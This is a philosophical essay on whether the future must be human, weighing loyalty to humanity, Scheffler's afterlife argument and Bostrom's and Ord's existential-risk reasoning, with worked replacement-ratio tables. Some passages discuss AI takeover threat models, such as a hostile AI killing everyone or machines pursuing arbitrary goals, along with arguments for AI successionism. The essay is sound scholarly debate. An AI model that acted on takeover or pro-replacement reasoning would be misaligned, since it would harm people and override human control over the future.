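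Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it amounts to a chromosomal structure or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon, and supposes that we would hardly care. Grau agrees, but argues that "human" in ordinary moral thought is an everyday idea of our own kind, older than genetics, and that it would include the silicon people. This answers the charge that loyalty to humans is loyalty to chromosomes. But if silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, perhaps machines that have grown up among us can be too, and loyalty to humans would no longer require *Homo sapiens*.

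The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a related attitude, a bias towards keeping a valuable thing that already exists even when something better could replace it. We might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid to make room for a finer one, or keep a battered dining table because of the family conversations that took place around it. Cohen thought we have both kinds of reason to preserve human beings, because they are valuable and because they are us. He would even want to keep some of our bad traits, perhaps including envy. He accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh the bias. Because the bias favours whoever already exists, it would count in favour of keeping machines once they had replaced us.

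### The family analogy

Opponents of AI successionism, the view that we should welcome replacement by better artificial beings, have recently put the argument in terms of family. They reason that I love my sister more than a stranger with the same qualities, and that I would not have my family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. On this view, a preference for humanity is the same sort of preference on a larger scale. It doesn't require anyone else to share it, and it doesn't imply that value can exist only in biological humans, a claim that even people who argue this way admit would be hard to defend.

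Critics object that the preference for humans comes from biology, which also gives people an urge to hurt those who oppose them. Decent people work hard to suppress that urge, so people can have an instinct without endorsing it. The usual reply is that the urge to hurt people wrecks other things we want, whereas love of family mostly does not. This is true of family love in ordinary life, but it is less clear for a preference for humans, which could conflict with a wish to see as much joy in the world as possible, whoever feels it. Other critics think we might come to love our successors as we love children, and perhaps more than we love one another. If so, the family analogy would favour the successors, since people love adopted children without shared descent.

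Another defence of siding with humans is that only the preferences of existing beings count. Most living people probably do not want AI to replace humanity, and unbuilt machines have no wish to exist that we could frustrate. Some critics object that beings who would be glad to be alive seem to matter even before anyone creates them. The defence also proves less than its supporters want, because future humans do not exist yet either. If failing to create happy machines wrongs no one, neither does failing to create happy humans, and only those alive to see a peaceful end to humanity would have a complaint against it.

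Family love also extends over only a few generations. A person's expected genetic share in a descendant halves with each generation, falling to about 0.1 per cent after ten generations, or roughly 250 years. Love does not depend on genetic share, but it does tend to depend on knowing people, and few parents feel much about their descendants 40 generations on.

### When the grandchildren stop looking like us

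Group loyalty extends further into the future than family love, because people can be loyal to the group itself as well as to its present members. A Basque who works to keep the language alive hopes that future generations of Basques will speak it. People can want humanity to continue in the same way, but over a million years it is hard to say what would count as continuing.

Suppose that each generation differs from its parents in one of 1,000 features, a new feature each time, and that people recognise others as their own kind if they share at least 900 of them. Parents and children share 999, so every generation recognises the next, but the first generation would recognise its descendants for only 100 generations, or 2,500 years if a generation lasts 25. After 25,000 years none of the original features would be left, and a million years is 40,000 generations. The numbers are invented,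 and natural evolution is far slower, but genetic engineering or uploading could be faster.

If loyalty depends on resemblance, it ends after 2,500 years in this example, and the first generation has no more reason to side with its distant descendants than with likeable aliens. If loyalty follows an unbroken line of descent, it never ends, but it also extends to chimpanzees, because a similar line leads from us back to our shared ancestor and forward to the chimpanzees alive today. Williams plainly does not count them as us. Restricting loyalty to our own descendants excludes chimpanzees, but it still commits us to descendants who have lost love, curiosity and even consciousness, as long as they lost them gradually enough. Hardly anyone would want to be loyal to those descendants, so something besides descent must matter.

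Some opponents of successionism propose endorsement as the extra condition. They accept very gradual change if each generation approves of the next and nobody is pushed aside. They contrast this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. They would also accept, in principle, a faithful high-speed simulation of our future evolution if everyone along the way really lived, because each life matters for its own sake.

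The condition rules out sudden replacement, but it is a weak guide to where a long process should end. People of 40 often approve of changes in themselves that would have horrified them at 25, partly because those changes shaped the person now judging them, so a long series of such approvals could lead almost anywhere. If a gradual path from humans to machines can be acceptable, the objection to successionism is about how the handover happens, which is a centrist concern rather than a geocentric one.

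Loyalty is therefore strongest over a generation or a century, when the people to be replaced are ourselves and those we know. It is also separate from the replacement ratio. Someone could agree that a future of machines would be just as good, so that the ratio is 1, and still side with humans, as a mother can admit that her neighbour's son is as good as her own and still side with her own. But loyalty gives the members of any group a reason to side with that group, so if the Earth's inhabitants in a million years are machines, Williams's argument will give them as much reason to side with machines as it gives us to side with humans.

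## Scheffler's argument that present lives depend on future people

In *The Afterlife*, the New York University philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that much of what people do now would seem pointless to them if they knew that nobody was coming after them. By "afterlife" he means the lives that other people lead after one's own death, not personal survival, which he does not believe in. If he is right, people alive today have a reason to want humans to continue that does not rest on loyalty to the species. They need later people for the sake of their own lives, whether or not those people would make the universe better. How many later people they need, and for how long, is less clear.

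### Two ways for humanity to end

Scheffler first asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. This doomsday scenario does not shorten their lives, so any dismay they feel cannot be about their own deaths. Scheffler thinks that few people would be indifferent. He also doubts that many would decide whether the asteroid was bad on balance by weighing the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and injustice. He concludes that people care about things they will never experience, that they want what they value to last, and that they care about more than getting the best overall result.

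These conclusions do not quite follow. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, points out that someone who thinks only experiences matter could still be horrified by what the last people would go through. Anyone deciding whether to prevent extinction would also want to know how good the future lives would be.

The asteroid also kills your children and friends early, which is horrible enough to hide every other reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to an infertility scenario from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men* and Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film of it. The novel takes place in 2021, when no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can expect a normal life span, so distress about the future can't be grief at the early deaths of people you love. Scheffler admits that it might still be partly about the end of a nation or a religion, but he thinks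 the end of humanity would trouble people in its own right.

In James's story, suicides increase and apathy spreads. People lose interest even in sex, and the British government opens pornography shops to revive it. Some people treat dolls and pets as babies. The main character, an Oxford academic, keeps trying to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but seldom succeeds. Scheffler assumes only that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to take part in them and care less about how they turned out.

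### What would lose its point

Cancer research is Scheffler's clearest example. A cure may be decades away, and most of its value lies in the suffering it would prevent long afterwards. If doomsday were approaching, researchers would probably never find the cure, and even if they found it tomorrow, few people would live to benefit. The same is largely true of making buildings safer in earthquakes and of much political reform. The example shows more than that people give up on impossible goals, because researchers already work happily towards a cure they do not expect to live to see. The prospect of everyone's death would spoil that work for them, even though the prospect of their own does not.

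Scholarship is a less certain case. A historian writing about Bulgaria's wars usually has readers in mind, and an infertile world would still have readers for some time. Scheffler isn't sure whether the historian would carry on, or whether giving up would be a mistake. Raising children depends more clearly on the future. Fewer people would want children who would die within thirty days of their parents, and in an infertile world nobody could choose to have them. Teachers would also have fewer and eventually no pupils as the last children grew up.

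The argument is weakest for ordinary pleasures. Following James, Scheffler suggests that even a good meal might be less rewarding, because we think of such things as parts of a good life and of each life as one link in a chain of generations. But the philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the published lectures in Boston Review, thinks that the joy of eating, dancing, talking or making love is complete when it happens and does not need later people to make it worthwhile. Scheffler himself accepts that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that putting a hotel on a Monopoly board would be no more pointless than before. He also expects friendship to remain important.

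Ernest Partridge had earlier argued more broadly that people have a basic need for "self transcendence". He thought that well-functioning people identify with communities, places, causes and ideals outside themselves, and hope that these will flourish after they die. He cited wills, posthumous publications and lasting trusts, such as the one behind the Nobel Prize, as evidence. He wrote that without the idea of posterity, our lives would be "confined, empty, bleak, pointless".

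In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) considers this greatly exaggerated. Most people's goals, such as graduating, marrying, having a career or travelling, fit within a lifetime. He doubts that people who deliver the mail or look after hospital patients care whether they leave a trace that lasts for thousands of years. Scheffler could answer that people take posterity so much for granted that they don't notice how much they rely on it. Even so, Partridge's evidence does not extend far into the future. Most wills benefit people who are already alive, so they show that people care what happens after their death, but not that they need distant generations.

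### Alvy Singer's homework

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. A doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler observes that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his natural life span. The two cases differ only in when humanity ends.

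Scheffler assumes that humanity's distant end doesn't trouble most people. They need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after they die, but not forever. In a 2013 newspaper essay, *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, Scheffler says that most of us take it for granted that the human race will outlast us "at least for a while". He isn't sure that we have a reason to be satisfied with this. He guesses that we judge what matters on the scale of daily life and don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking.

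If that were the whole explanation, our calm would be a failure of imagination, and Alvy might be right. Scheffler's own examples suggest a better explanation: human projects extend only so far into the future. Parents want their children to have full lives, which takes about 80 years. A cancer researcher wants a cure and several generations of patients to use it. William Faulkner, whom Trisel quotes, said that a writer hopes to move readers a thousand years later, and few people aim further ahead. Hardly any project fails because of something that happens in a billion years. Alvy should benefit from his homework within a few decades, so the expanding universe is no reason to neglect it.

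But the people of the next few centuries will have projects of their own, which will depend on people later still. Johnston argues that this could make humanity a kind of Ponzi scheme, in which each generation's investment is sound only if another generation follows. Suppose nobody can live a worthwhile life unless later people live worthwhile lives too. Humanity will certainly end one day, and the last generation will have no successors, so its members' lives would not be worthwhile. Then neither would their parents' lives, or their grandparents', and so on back to the first humans.

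The chain breaks if part of a life's value does not depend on the future. Let *d* be the share of a generation's value that depends on how well the next generation's lives go, and let a generation with endless descendants be worth 1. The last generation keeps only the independent share, 1 − *d*. The generation before it has the same independent share plus *d* times the value of the last generation, which makes 1 − *d*². Continuing backwards, a generation with *k* generations still to come is worth

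*V* = 1 − *d*ᵏ⁺¹

The table assumes 25 years to a generation and tries two values of *d*.

| Generations still to come | Years | *V* if *d* = 0.4 | *V* if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 250 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 43 | 1,075 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If *d*, the share of a life's value that depends on the next generation, is two-fifths, a century of descendants is nearly as good as an endless line of them. If *d* is nine-tenths, it takes about 1,100 years of descendants to come that close. The Ponzi result follows only when *d* is exactly 1, because every generation's lives are then worth nothing. The values two-fifths and nine-tenths are invented, but unless the true share is extremely close to 1, the end of humanity greatly reduces the value of life only for people who live within a few centuries of it. Johnston's examples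 of joy are good evidence that the share is well below 1.

### What length of survival the argument supports

Suppose again that humans die out in 300 years, or 12 generations from now. On these figures, people alive today would lose almost nothing if *d* is 0.4 and about a quarter of the value of their lives if it is 0.9. Most of the loss falls on those born in the final century, who would have strong reasons to want humanity to last longer. The last generation would have such reasons whenever extinction came. The philosopher James Lenman calls these generation-centred reasons, and they belong to whoever is alive at the time. They don't give us a comparable reason to care whether humanity lasts one million years or two.

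Johnston concludes that someone who wants humanity to continue only because their own projects need it could accept disastrous global warming if it came after the next few generations. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, had also objected that he had found a self-regarding reason to want later people, not an unexpected lack of egoism. Johnston reports Scheffler's reply that the word "egoism" matters little. But the motive does affect how far ahead a person cares, because concern for one's own projects extends only as far as the projects do.

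Anyone who wants humanity to last for a million years therefore needs another argument. Cholbi describes one for people who take the impersonal standpoint and don't wish to see their own values live on. If human lives are good on the whole, more time means more good lives. This argument has no built-in time limit, but it doesn't obviously require the lives to be human.

### Whether loneliness and neglect explain the despair

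In an infertile society, the last person would die within about 120 years of the last birth, by Trisel's estimate, and for much of that time a shrinking number of old people would have to look after one another. So people might dread infertility because they feared being old and helpless in a collapsing economy. Scheffler grants that this is part of the explanation, but he replies that people would still regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if robots could guarantee everyone a comfortable old age. Some might say that the real catastrophe is the end of society. Scheffler answers that this is the same thing, since no living person dies any sooner and the only difference from ordinary life is that nobody new is born.

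Scheffler's replies rest on his sense of how people would feel, which James's story does little to support. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, notes that society in the novel breaks down partly because people hoard goods for an old age in which nobody will look after them. In the film, the fighting continues even after a baby is born. Scheffler himself says that a novelist's guesses have no special authority. A fairer test would be a world in which shops stayed open and hospitals stayed staffed until the last person died, but nobody knows how miserable people would be in it.

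The distress could also come from shock. Most people in the infertility scenario grew up expecting humanity to go on, whereas everyone grows up knowing that they will die. Scheffler doubts that people raised as the last generation would be much better off. He thinks they would lack confidence in their activities from the start. This seems likely for activities like cancer research but less likely for ordinary pleasures, since they might learn to build their lives around things that do not depend on future people.

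Hiller mainly targets Scheffler's stronger claim that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Scheffler argues that nobody treats the fact that everyone now alive will die as a crisis, whereas global infertility would be a catastrophe. Hiller compares this to a walker who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If the apples go bad, the walker can survive on the oranges, but if the oranges then go bad too, the walker dies. This does not show that oranges are worth more than apples, since the apples would seem more valuable if the oranges had gone bad first. Likewise, people in the infertility scenario face both their own deaths and the absence of later generations. To compare the two losses, we would have to ask whether people would give up all future generations in return for living on indefinitely themselves,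 and Hiller suspects that they would.

His objection does not affect the more modest claim that mortal people depend on later people, but it does suggest why they do. If today's researchers could live for another thousand years, they could finish their own work and see patients benefit from it. Most projects need someone to carry them on and benefit from them, and because we die, that has to be someone other than us.

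### Whether losing heart would be reasonable

Even if Scheffler has correctly predicted how people would feel, they might be wrong to feel that way. Travis Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018), asks how people ought to react. Scheffler recognizes that his conjecture directly supports only the claim that people would stop caring about many things if they no longer believed in a human future. He then argues that people also take the actual value of those things to depend on whether humanity does have a future.

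To show this, he imagines an all-powerful being that offers to restore our interest in our activities, either by bringing back the human future or by giving us a drug that makes us falsely believe in one. Few people would think the drug just as good, because it would leave them caring about activities they had no good reason to care about. So we seem to treat the future itself, and not just our confidence in it, as part of what makes our activities worthwhile.

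Scheffler admits that we could be mistaken about this. He thinks a mistake is unlikely for cancer research, and he is right, since a cure that nobody lives to use prevents no suffering. He sees some appeal in both answers for intellectual work. A historian in an infertile world who worked out why a war began would understand it just as well as one with readers in the next century, so at least part of the value would remain. People can also change what they do. A researcher who gave up looking for a cure could look after people who are ill now, and her life need not be worse.

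### Whether the later people have to be human

In a footnote, Scheffler supposes that humans are about to disappear but that a new species of non-human persons will suddenly emerge. If we want later beings to share our values and keep up our traditions, non-human heirs might do just as well as humans, and humans with other values would not help. He thinks such heirs might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts that we would find them as good as human successors. People like to imagine that they would feel at home in the future if they could see it. Scheffler compares such a future to a party that one had to leave early, and he doubts that non-human persons would give us the same feeling.

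His examples differ in whether they depend on future humans. The historian needs readers who are curious about Bulgaria's wars, but they could be machines. A conservationist may need no people at all. Trisel cites the philosopher Paul Taylor, who thought the rest of life on Earth would probably do better without us. Cancer research is useless to beings who don't get cancer, though they might be interested in what was learned along the way. A parent who wants grandchildren would not be satisfied to learn that someone else will inherit human knowledge. Projects that need only knowledge to continue are easier to hand over to successors than projects about human bodies and families.

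Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, holds that we have reason to care about humanity's fate because we are attached to it, not because our lives get their meaning from contributing to it. This would make humans even harder to replace, since successors who took over every unfinished project would not necessarily satisfy that attachment. Similarly, a widow does not stop missing her husband because someone else can finish building his boat. The need for humans would then be constitutive, as it usually is on the geocentric position.

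But attachment and the feeling of being at home depend on some familiarity, so they weaken as our descendants change, much as loyalty based on resemblance does. Scheffler says we want humans to survive even though their values will change in ways we cannot foresee and might not welcome. That is easier to believe of our great-grandchildren than of people 50,000 years from now.

For the next few generations, Scheffler's argument strongly supports the geocentric position. If no more humans were born, many people alive now would lose things that give their lives a point, and non-human heirs could make up for only some of that loss. A thousand years from now, few of today's projects will still depend on anyone, and our descendants may be hardly more familiar to us than non-human successors. The argument therefore gives people alive today little reason to insist that the future be human from then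 on.

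## The existential-risk argument that humans must decide what comes next

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his former colleague Toby Ord think that nearly everything at stake in humanity's survival lies beyond the thousand years or so that Scheffler's argument covers. They argue that the future could be vast, that present dangers could destroy it, and that only humans can now prevent this. On their view, human decisions over a few centuries matter enormously for the sake of a future that need not contain any humans. This is probably the most influential version of the centrist position.

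### What counts as an existential risk

When Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, he defined it as a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Anthis, 2022, *The Future Might Not Be So Great*). The definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*. Humans could slowly turn themselves into something else, or leave the world to machines they had built well, without an existential catastrophe. But if a world government ended moral and scientific progress and nobody could ever overthrow it, that would be an existential catastrophe even if every human survived and the population kept growing.

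In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorts possible long-run futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, in which technology has fundamentally changed what people are. Extinction and posthumanity could both leave nobody much like us on Earth, but Bostrom regards extinction as a disaster and thinks posthumanity could be very good.

The definition is less clear about hostile successors. An AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with its own kind would be intelligent and would have come from Earth, so intelligent life would not have ended. This would be an existential catastrophe only if the AI had wasted the potential of Earth-originating life, and whether it did depends on what that potential was for. People who disagree about what is valuable can therefore accept the definition and still disagree about whether the event was a catastrophe.

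Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but in *The Precipice* he counts any new moral agents we bring about as part of humanity. He concentrates on humans because we know of no other beings that respond to moral reasons. If humans vanished tomorrow, animals would go on feeling pleasure and pain, but nobody would be trying to make the world better or fairer. This need for humans is instrumental, so a successor that could weigh moral reasons as well as we can would satisfy it.

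Humans may have less say over which technologies appear than over how people use them. Bostrom conjectures that, unless research effectively stops, we will eventually obtain every important capability that any possible technology could provide. Funding one line of research instead of another would then change only when those capabilities arrive and in what order. He adds that the outcome may still depend on that order, as well as on laws, culture, individual choices and luck. If he is right, it could matter a great deal whether people learn to control very powerful machines before or after they learn to build them.

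### How many lives could follow

The best-known estimates of what is at stake come from Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Anthis cites its main estimate, that about 10³⁸ human beings could exist if humanity colonised the Virgo supercluster, a group of some 47,000 galaxies around our own.

Bostrom took the supercluster to have about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that computers built around each star could carry out 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. Each star could then power 10²⁵ simulated human minds. His more cautious estimate assumed 10 billion biological humans living around each star.

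| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| People alive at one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |

If each life lasts about a century, a fully settled supercluster would contain that many new lives every hundred years.

The larger estimate, which is the famous one, is a million billion times the smaller one, so nearly all the lives it counts are computer simulations. Someone who insists on biological humans has to exclude them, but would still have 10²³ people at a time to care about, more than 10 trillion times the present population. The size of the future is therefore a reason to protect it on the geocentric position too.

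Both estimates assume that our descendants can reach the stars and use nearly all of them, and that no one else gets there first. The larger one also assumes that simulated brains are conscious. Doubts about these assumptions make little difference to the argument, because someone who gives the larger estimate only one chance in a million of being right still expects 10³² lives. Many people take this as a sign that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers, though they disagree about what should replace it.

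Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should worry much more about whether we reach this future than about how soon. If a civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of existing by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. His conclusion holds only if the extra lives are good and adding good lives makes the world better. James Lenman and some other philosophers deny the second condition.

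### Whether the danger is temporary

A vast future makes the present special only if what people do now has an unusual influence on it. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history". He meant the next few centuries, after which people might live independently on other planets and no single disaster could kill them all. Karnofsky thinks the decisive period could be this century. Peter Singer explains in a Common Dreams article that Karnofsky draws on work from the Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers there suggested in 2018 that intelligent life may be so rare that we are alone in the galaxy. In that case, nobody else will settle the galaxy if we don't. Singer had written in 2009 that astronomy shows our place in the universe is not particularly significant, but Karnofsky's argument led him to reconsider.

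The argument depends heavily on the danger passing. Ord estimates this century's risk at about one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect to see only five more centuries after this one. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that number only to six, because the later risks would remain.

Suppose instead that the risk falls to one in 10,000 per century after 2100. The expected number of later centuries is about 8,300 if this century keeps its one-in-six risk and 10,000 if people remove it, a gain of nearly 1,700. So anyone who thinks that the present is very dangerous, and that reducing the danger is worth more than almost anything else, must also believe that the world will soon become far safer.

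Settling other planets would help with some dangers. A colony on Mars would survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, but probably not hostile machines that could build rockets. Only better institutions, or powerful machines on our side, could protect us from those machines. Both are possible, but the claim that this century decides everything depends on a forecast about much later centuries, which we can't check against any record.

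### What replacement does to the sums

The usual calculation of existential risk compares a future full of people with an empty one. This works well for an asteroid strike, but if machines displaced humans, the alternative would be a future full of machines. The gain from preventing this depends on the replacement ratio, *R*.

Let *V* be the value of a future with humans and *p* the probability that something replaces them. The expected value of the future is (1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × *R* × *V*. Reducing the probability of replacement by Δ*p* therefore gains

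Δ*p* × (1 − *R*) × *V*

The table uses *V* = 100 and a reduction of one percentage point.

| *R* | Gain | What the judge believes about the future without humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | It contains nothing of value, as on the geocentric position |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | It is slightly worse |
| 1 | 0 | It is just as good, as on the nihilist position |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | It is better, so preventing replacement does harm |

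The centrist position has no row of its own because centrists think human choices help to decide what *R* will be. It therefore suggests another goal, improving the likely successors. If the chance of replacement is 50 per cent, improving them enough to raise *R* by 0.1 gains 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. This is five times the largest gain in the table, though it may also be much harder to achieve.

A judge who sets *R* at 1 can still oppose a violent takeover because it would kill about eight billion people. Those deaths would be terrible, even though they are a small loss compared with a billion-year future. But if the reason to delay advanced AI is to protect people now alive, their other interests count too. If a ten-year delay cut the risk of everyone's death by one percentage point, it would save 80 million people on average. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so about 600 million would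 die during the delay. If earlier AI could have saved more than about 13 per cent of them, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The comparison is crude, since many of those who die are old and would have had few years left, but it shows that concern for the living does not automatically favour caution.

### Whether machines would carry on what matters

Some utilitarians argue that *R* could well be close to 1 for an AI takeover. The machines might build a civilisation across many galaxies, and if they were conscious and flourished, an impartial judge would have no reason to wish they were human. These utilitarians argue that machines replacing humans would be much like one human generation replacing another, and that people who regard it as the loss of nearly all future value are giving their own species extra weight.

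Comparing machine successors to children understates how alike human generations are. Children inherit brains like their parents', with the same capacity for pain, joy and affection, and grow up among people who teach them what to care about. Nobody has to wonder whether children are conscious. A machine might share all of these traits with humans, or none of them.

Other people would also be delighted if minds unlike ours filled the universe with pleasures that no human could understand, but they think that *R* would be very low unless humans worked hard to raise it. Humans happen to want other beings to flourish in their own way, and machines would not acquire this value just by becoming intelligent. Most goals a machine could have do not involve anyone's happiness. A machine pursuing one of them might turn whole planets into copies of some tiny structure, with nobody there to enjoy the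 result. Consciousness could also be an accident of how our ancestors evolved, in which case machines might plan brilliantly and feel nothing.

Machines that learned from human writing, or that had to cooperate with one another, might develop some concern for others. Humans probably became kind partly because their ancestors depended on their neighbours. But weak concern may not be enough to ensure good treatment. Most people would like chickens to be happy if it cost nothing, yet people keep billions of them in miserable conditions.

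Neither side knows what very advanced machines would want. The possibility that they could turn out better or worse than us does not by itself make 1 a fair guess for *R*. If a successor is equally likely to be as good as us or worth nothing, the expected ratio is 0.5. The average is 1 only if the good possibilities exceed the human future by as much as the bad ones fall short of it.

The next table shows how several kinds of successor combine into an average. All the numbers are invented, and each judge's column gives the probability of each outcome.

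| Kind of successor | Value relative to a human future | Hopeful judge | Fearful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier and wiser than humans | 1.2 | 30% | 2% |
| About as good as humans | 1 | 40% | 3% |
| Conscious but dull | 0.1 | 15% | 10% |
| Not conscious | 0 | 10% | 80% |
| Mostly suffering | −1 | 5% | 5% |
| **Expected *R*** | | **0.73** | **0.01** |

A one-point cut in the probability of replacement gains about 0.28 for the hopeful judge and about 0.99 for the fearful one. They rank every kind of successor the same way and differ only over which kind is likely. Neither has to prefer humans for their own sake. The bottom row also affects the result far more than its small probability suggests. If a future of suffering is worth −10 instead of −1, the hopeful judge's expected ratio falls to about 0.28 and the fearful judge's to −0.44, which is worse than an empty universe.

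Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think that on nearly all moral views, a future shaped by human values would be better than one shaped by a machine with arbitrary goals. They point out that such a machine might create huge numbers of digital minds to work for it, without regard for how they felt. This is a reason to control what machines value, but it gives little reason to reject a successor that people had chosen with care. Daniel Faggella, who wants AI to replace us eventually, has proposed criteria for such a choice.

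### Whether the human future is worth having

The argument so far has assumed that *V* is positive, but a future with humans could contain more suffering than happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz first ask what would happen if humanity spread through space much as it is today, taking animals along. Surveys suggest that most people are fairly content with their lives. Most farmed animals live on factory farms, and their lives are probably not worth living. The lives of wild animals are harder to judge, but most wild animals are small and die soon after birth.

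The answer depends on how one compares these beings. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the total is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and an ant's about 250,000, so one human counts for roughly 340,000 ants under the first rule and fewer than 600 under the second. Nobody has a good argument for choosing either rule, so this method cannot establish even whether *V* is positive.

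Brauner and Grosse-Holz place more weight on what future people would want. Later people will have powerful tools, and their values might match those we would hold after long reflection, be unrelated to them, or be their exact opposite. There are so many possible values that an exact opposite is unlikely. People who care about happiness will therefore probably put much more effort into creating it than sadists will put into creating misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that *V* is positive on most views that judge the future by the welfare of those in it, except those that put preventing suffering far ahead of everything else.

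Factory farming shows how this reasoning could go wrong. Hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer, but they suffer because people want cheap meat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that the same could happen to digital minds that future people make for work or entertainment, and that such minds might greatly outnumber their owners. They reply that even a little concern for these minds could prevent much of this suffering, because makers can design a digital mind to enjoy its work, whereas farmers cannot easily remove the capacity for pain that evolution gave animals.

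Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute to study which beings people include in their moral concern, is much less confident. His reasons to expect a good future include past declines in violence, poverty and disease, people's tendency to want good more than harm, and the benefits of cooperation. His reasons for doubt include humanity's record of cruelty to people and animals, and its desire for power and status. He also thinks the beings who can suffer may lack the power to protect themselves. Someone could even create suffering deliberately, for instance by threatening to torture simulated people unless a rival gives up territory. Suffering may also be easier to produce than happiness, since a good life needs many things to go right and a single lasting agony can ruin it.

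Anthis scored the arguments and combined the scores by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how his answer varied with the method, not how likely good and bad futures are. He also warns that many of the arguments overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. The exercise is still useful because it shows that someone who has thought carefully about the question can consider the same evidence as Brauner and Grosse-Holz and reach a negative answer where theirs was positive.

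The main disagreement is over whether the powerful will care about the powerless. History supports both answers. Campaigns ended legal slavery in most of the world, but the number of animals on factory farms has grown enormously since then.

Even someone who thinks that the human future will be bad may have reason to protect it, because whatever replaces humans could be worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that something else may take our place if we die out. Another species could evolve a technological civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth remains habitable, or aliens or machines could spread through this part of space. Suppose that *V* is −100 and the replacement would be worth −200. *R* is then 2, and lowering the probability of replacement by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 − 2) × (−100) = 1, the same as the geocentric judge gains when *V* is 100.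 If humans would leave an empty universe, *R* is 0 and the same reduction loses 1. When *V* is negative, a replacement ratio above 1 means that the successors are worse than we are.

### Leaving the choice to later people

A common reply to uncertainty about *V* is that we should survive and let our descendants decide. If they learn that spreading through space would be terrible, they can refrain, whereas extinction is irreversible. Survival therefore has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until we know more.

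Suppose that the human future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. If people could not change course, its expected value would be 0. If people heading for the bad future always noticed and stopped, making it worth 0 instead of −100, the expected value would be 50. If they stopped only one time in ten, the expected value would be 5.

The one-in-ten estimate may be too high. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people wise and unselfish enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would have settled it fairly well. The worst futures are likely to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not hold back. In one of the paper's models, the value of the future lay between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90 per cent confidence, and option value added only 0.07.

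Anthis adds that the reply is circular when used against pessimists. They doubt that humanity will use its options well, so telling them that later people will use this option well assumes what they dispute. He also points out that a civilisation can't be shut down at will, since nobody can call back self-copying probes once they have left for other stars. He still accepts that survival leaves more possible futures open than extinction does.

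Option value is more persuasive as a reason not to hand the world to machines yet. Suppose the machines are equally likely to be twice as good as us or worth nothing, so the expected *R* is 1, and we can either replace humans now or wait until we know which is true. If *V* is 100, replacing humans now is worth 100 on average, and so is never replacing them. But waiting and then choosing correctly is worth 200 if the machines are good and 100 if they are not, because we would keep the human future, so the average is 150.

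A person can therefore think that machines are on average as valuable as humans and still have a strong reason to delay a handover. This separates the centrist position from the nihilist one even when both start from the same estimate of *R*. In this example, waiting is not worthwhile if it carries more than a one-in-three chance of some other catastrophe that leaves nothing behind. Waiting also gains nothing if those who decide choose no better than chance. The case for human control over the succession depends on humans becoming wiser before they choose, which a long delay makes possible but does not guarantee.

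### Surviving or doing better

People who accept most of this argument still disagree about whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which intelligent life survives. Anthis distinguishes population risks, which affect how many individuals will exist, from quality risks, which affect how good their lives will be, and favours more work on quality. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) also makes a case for improving these futures. He argues that a nearly ideal future is fragile because its value is the product of many factors. A society that had to get five things right, and managed each 80 per cent as well as possible, would achieve only about a third of the value available.

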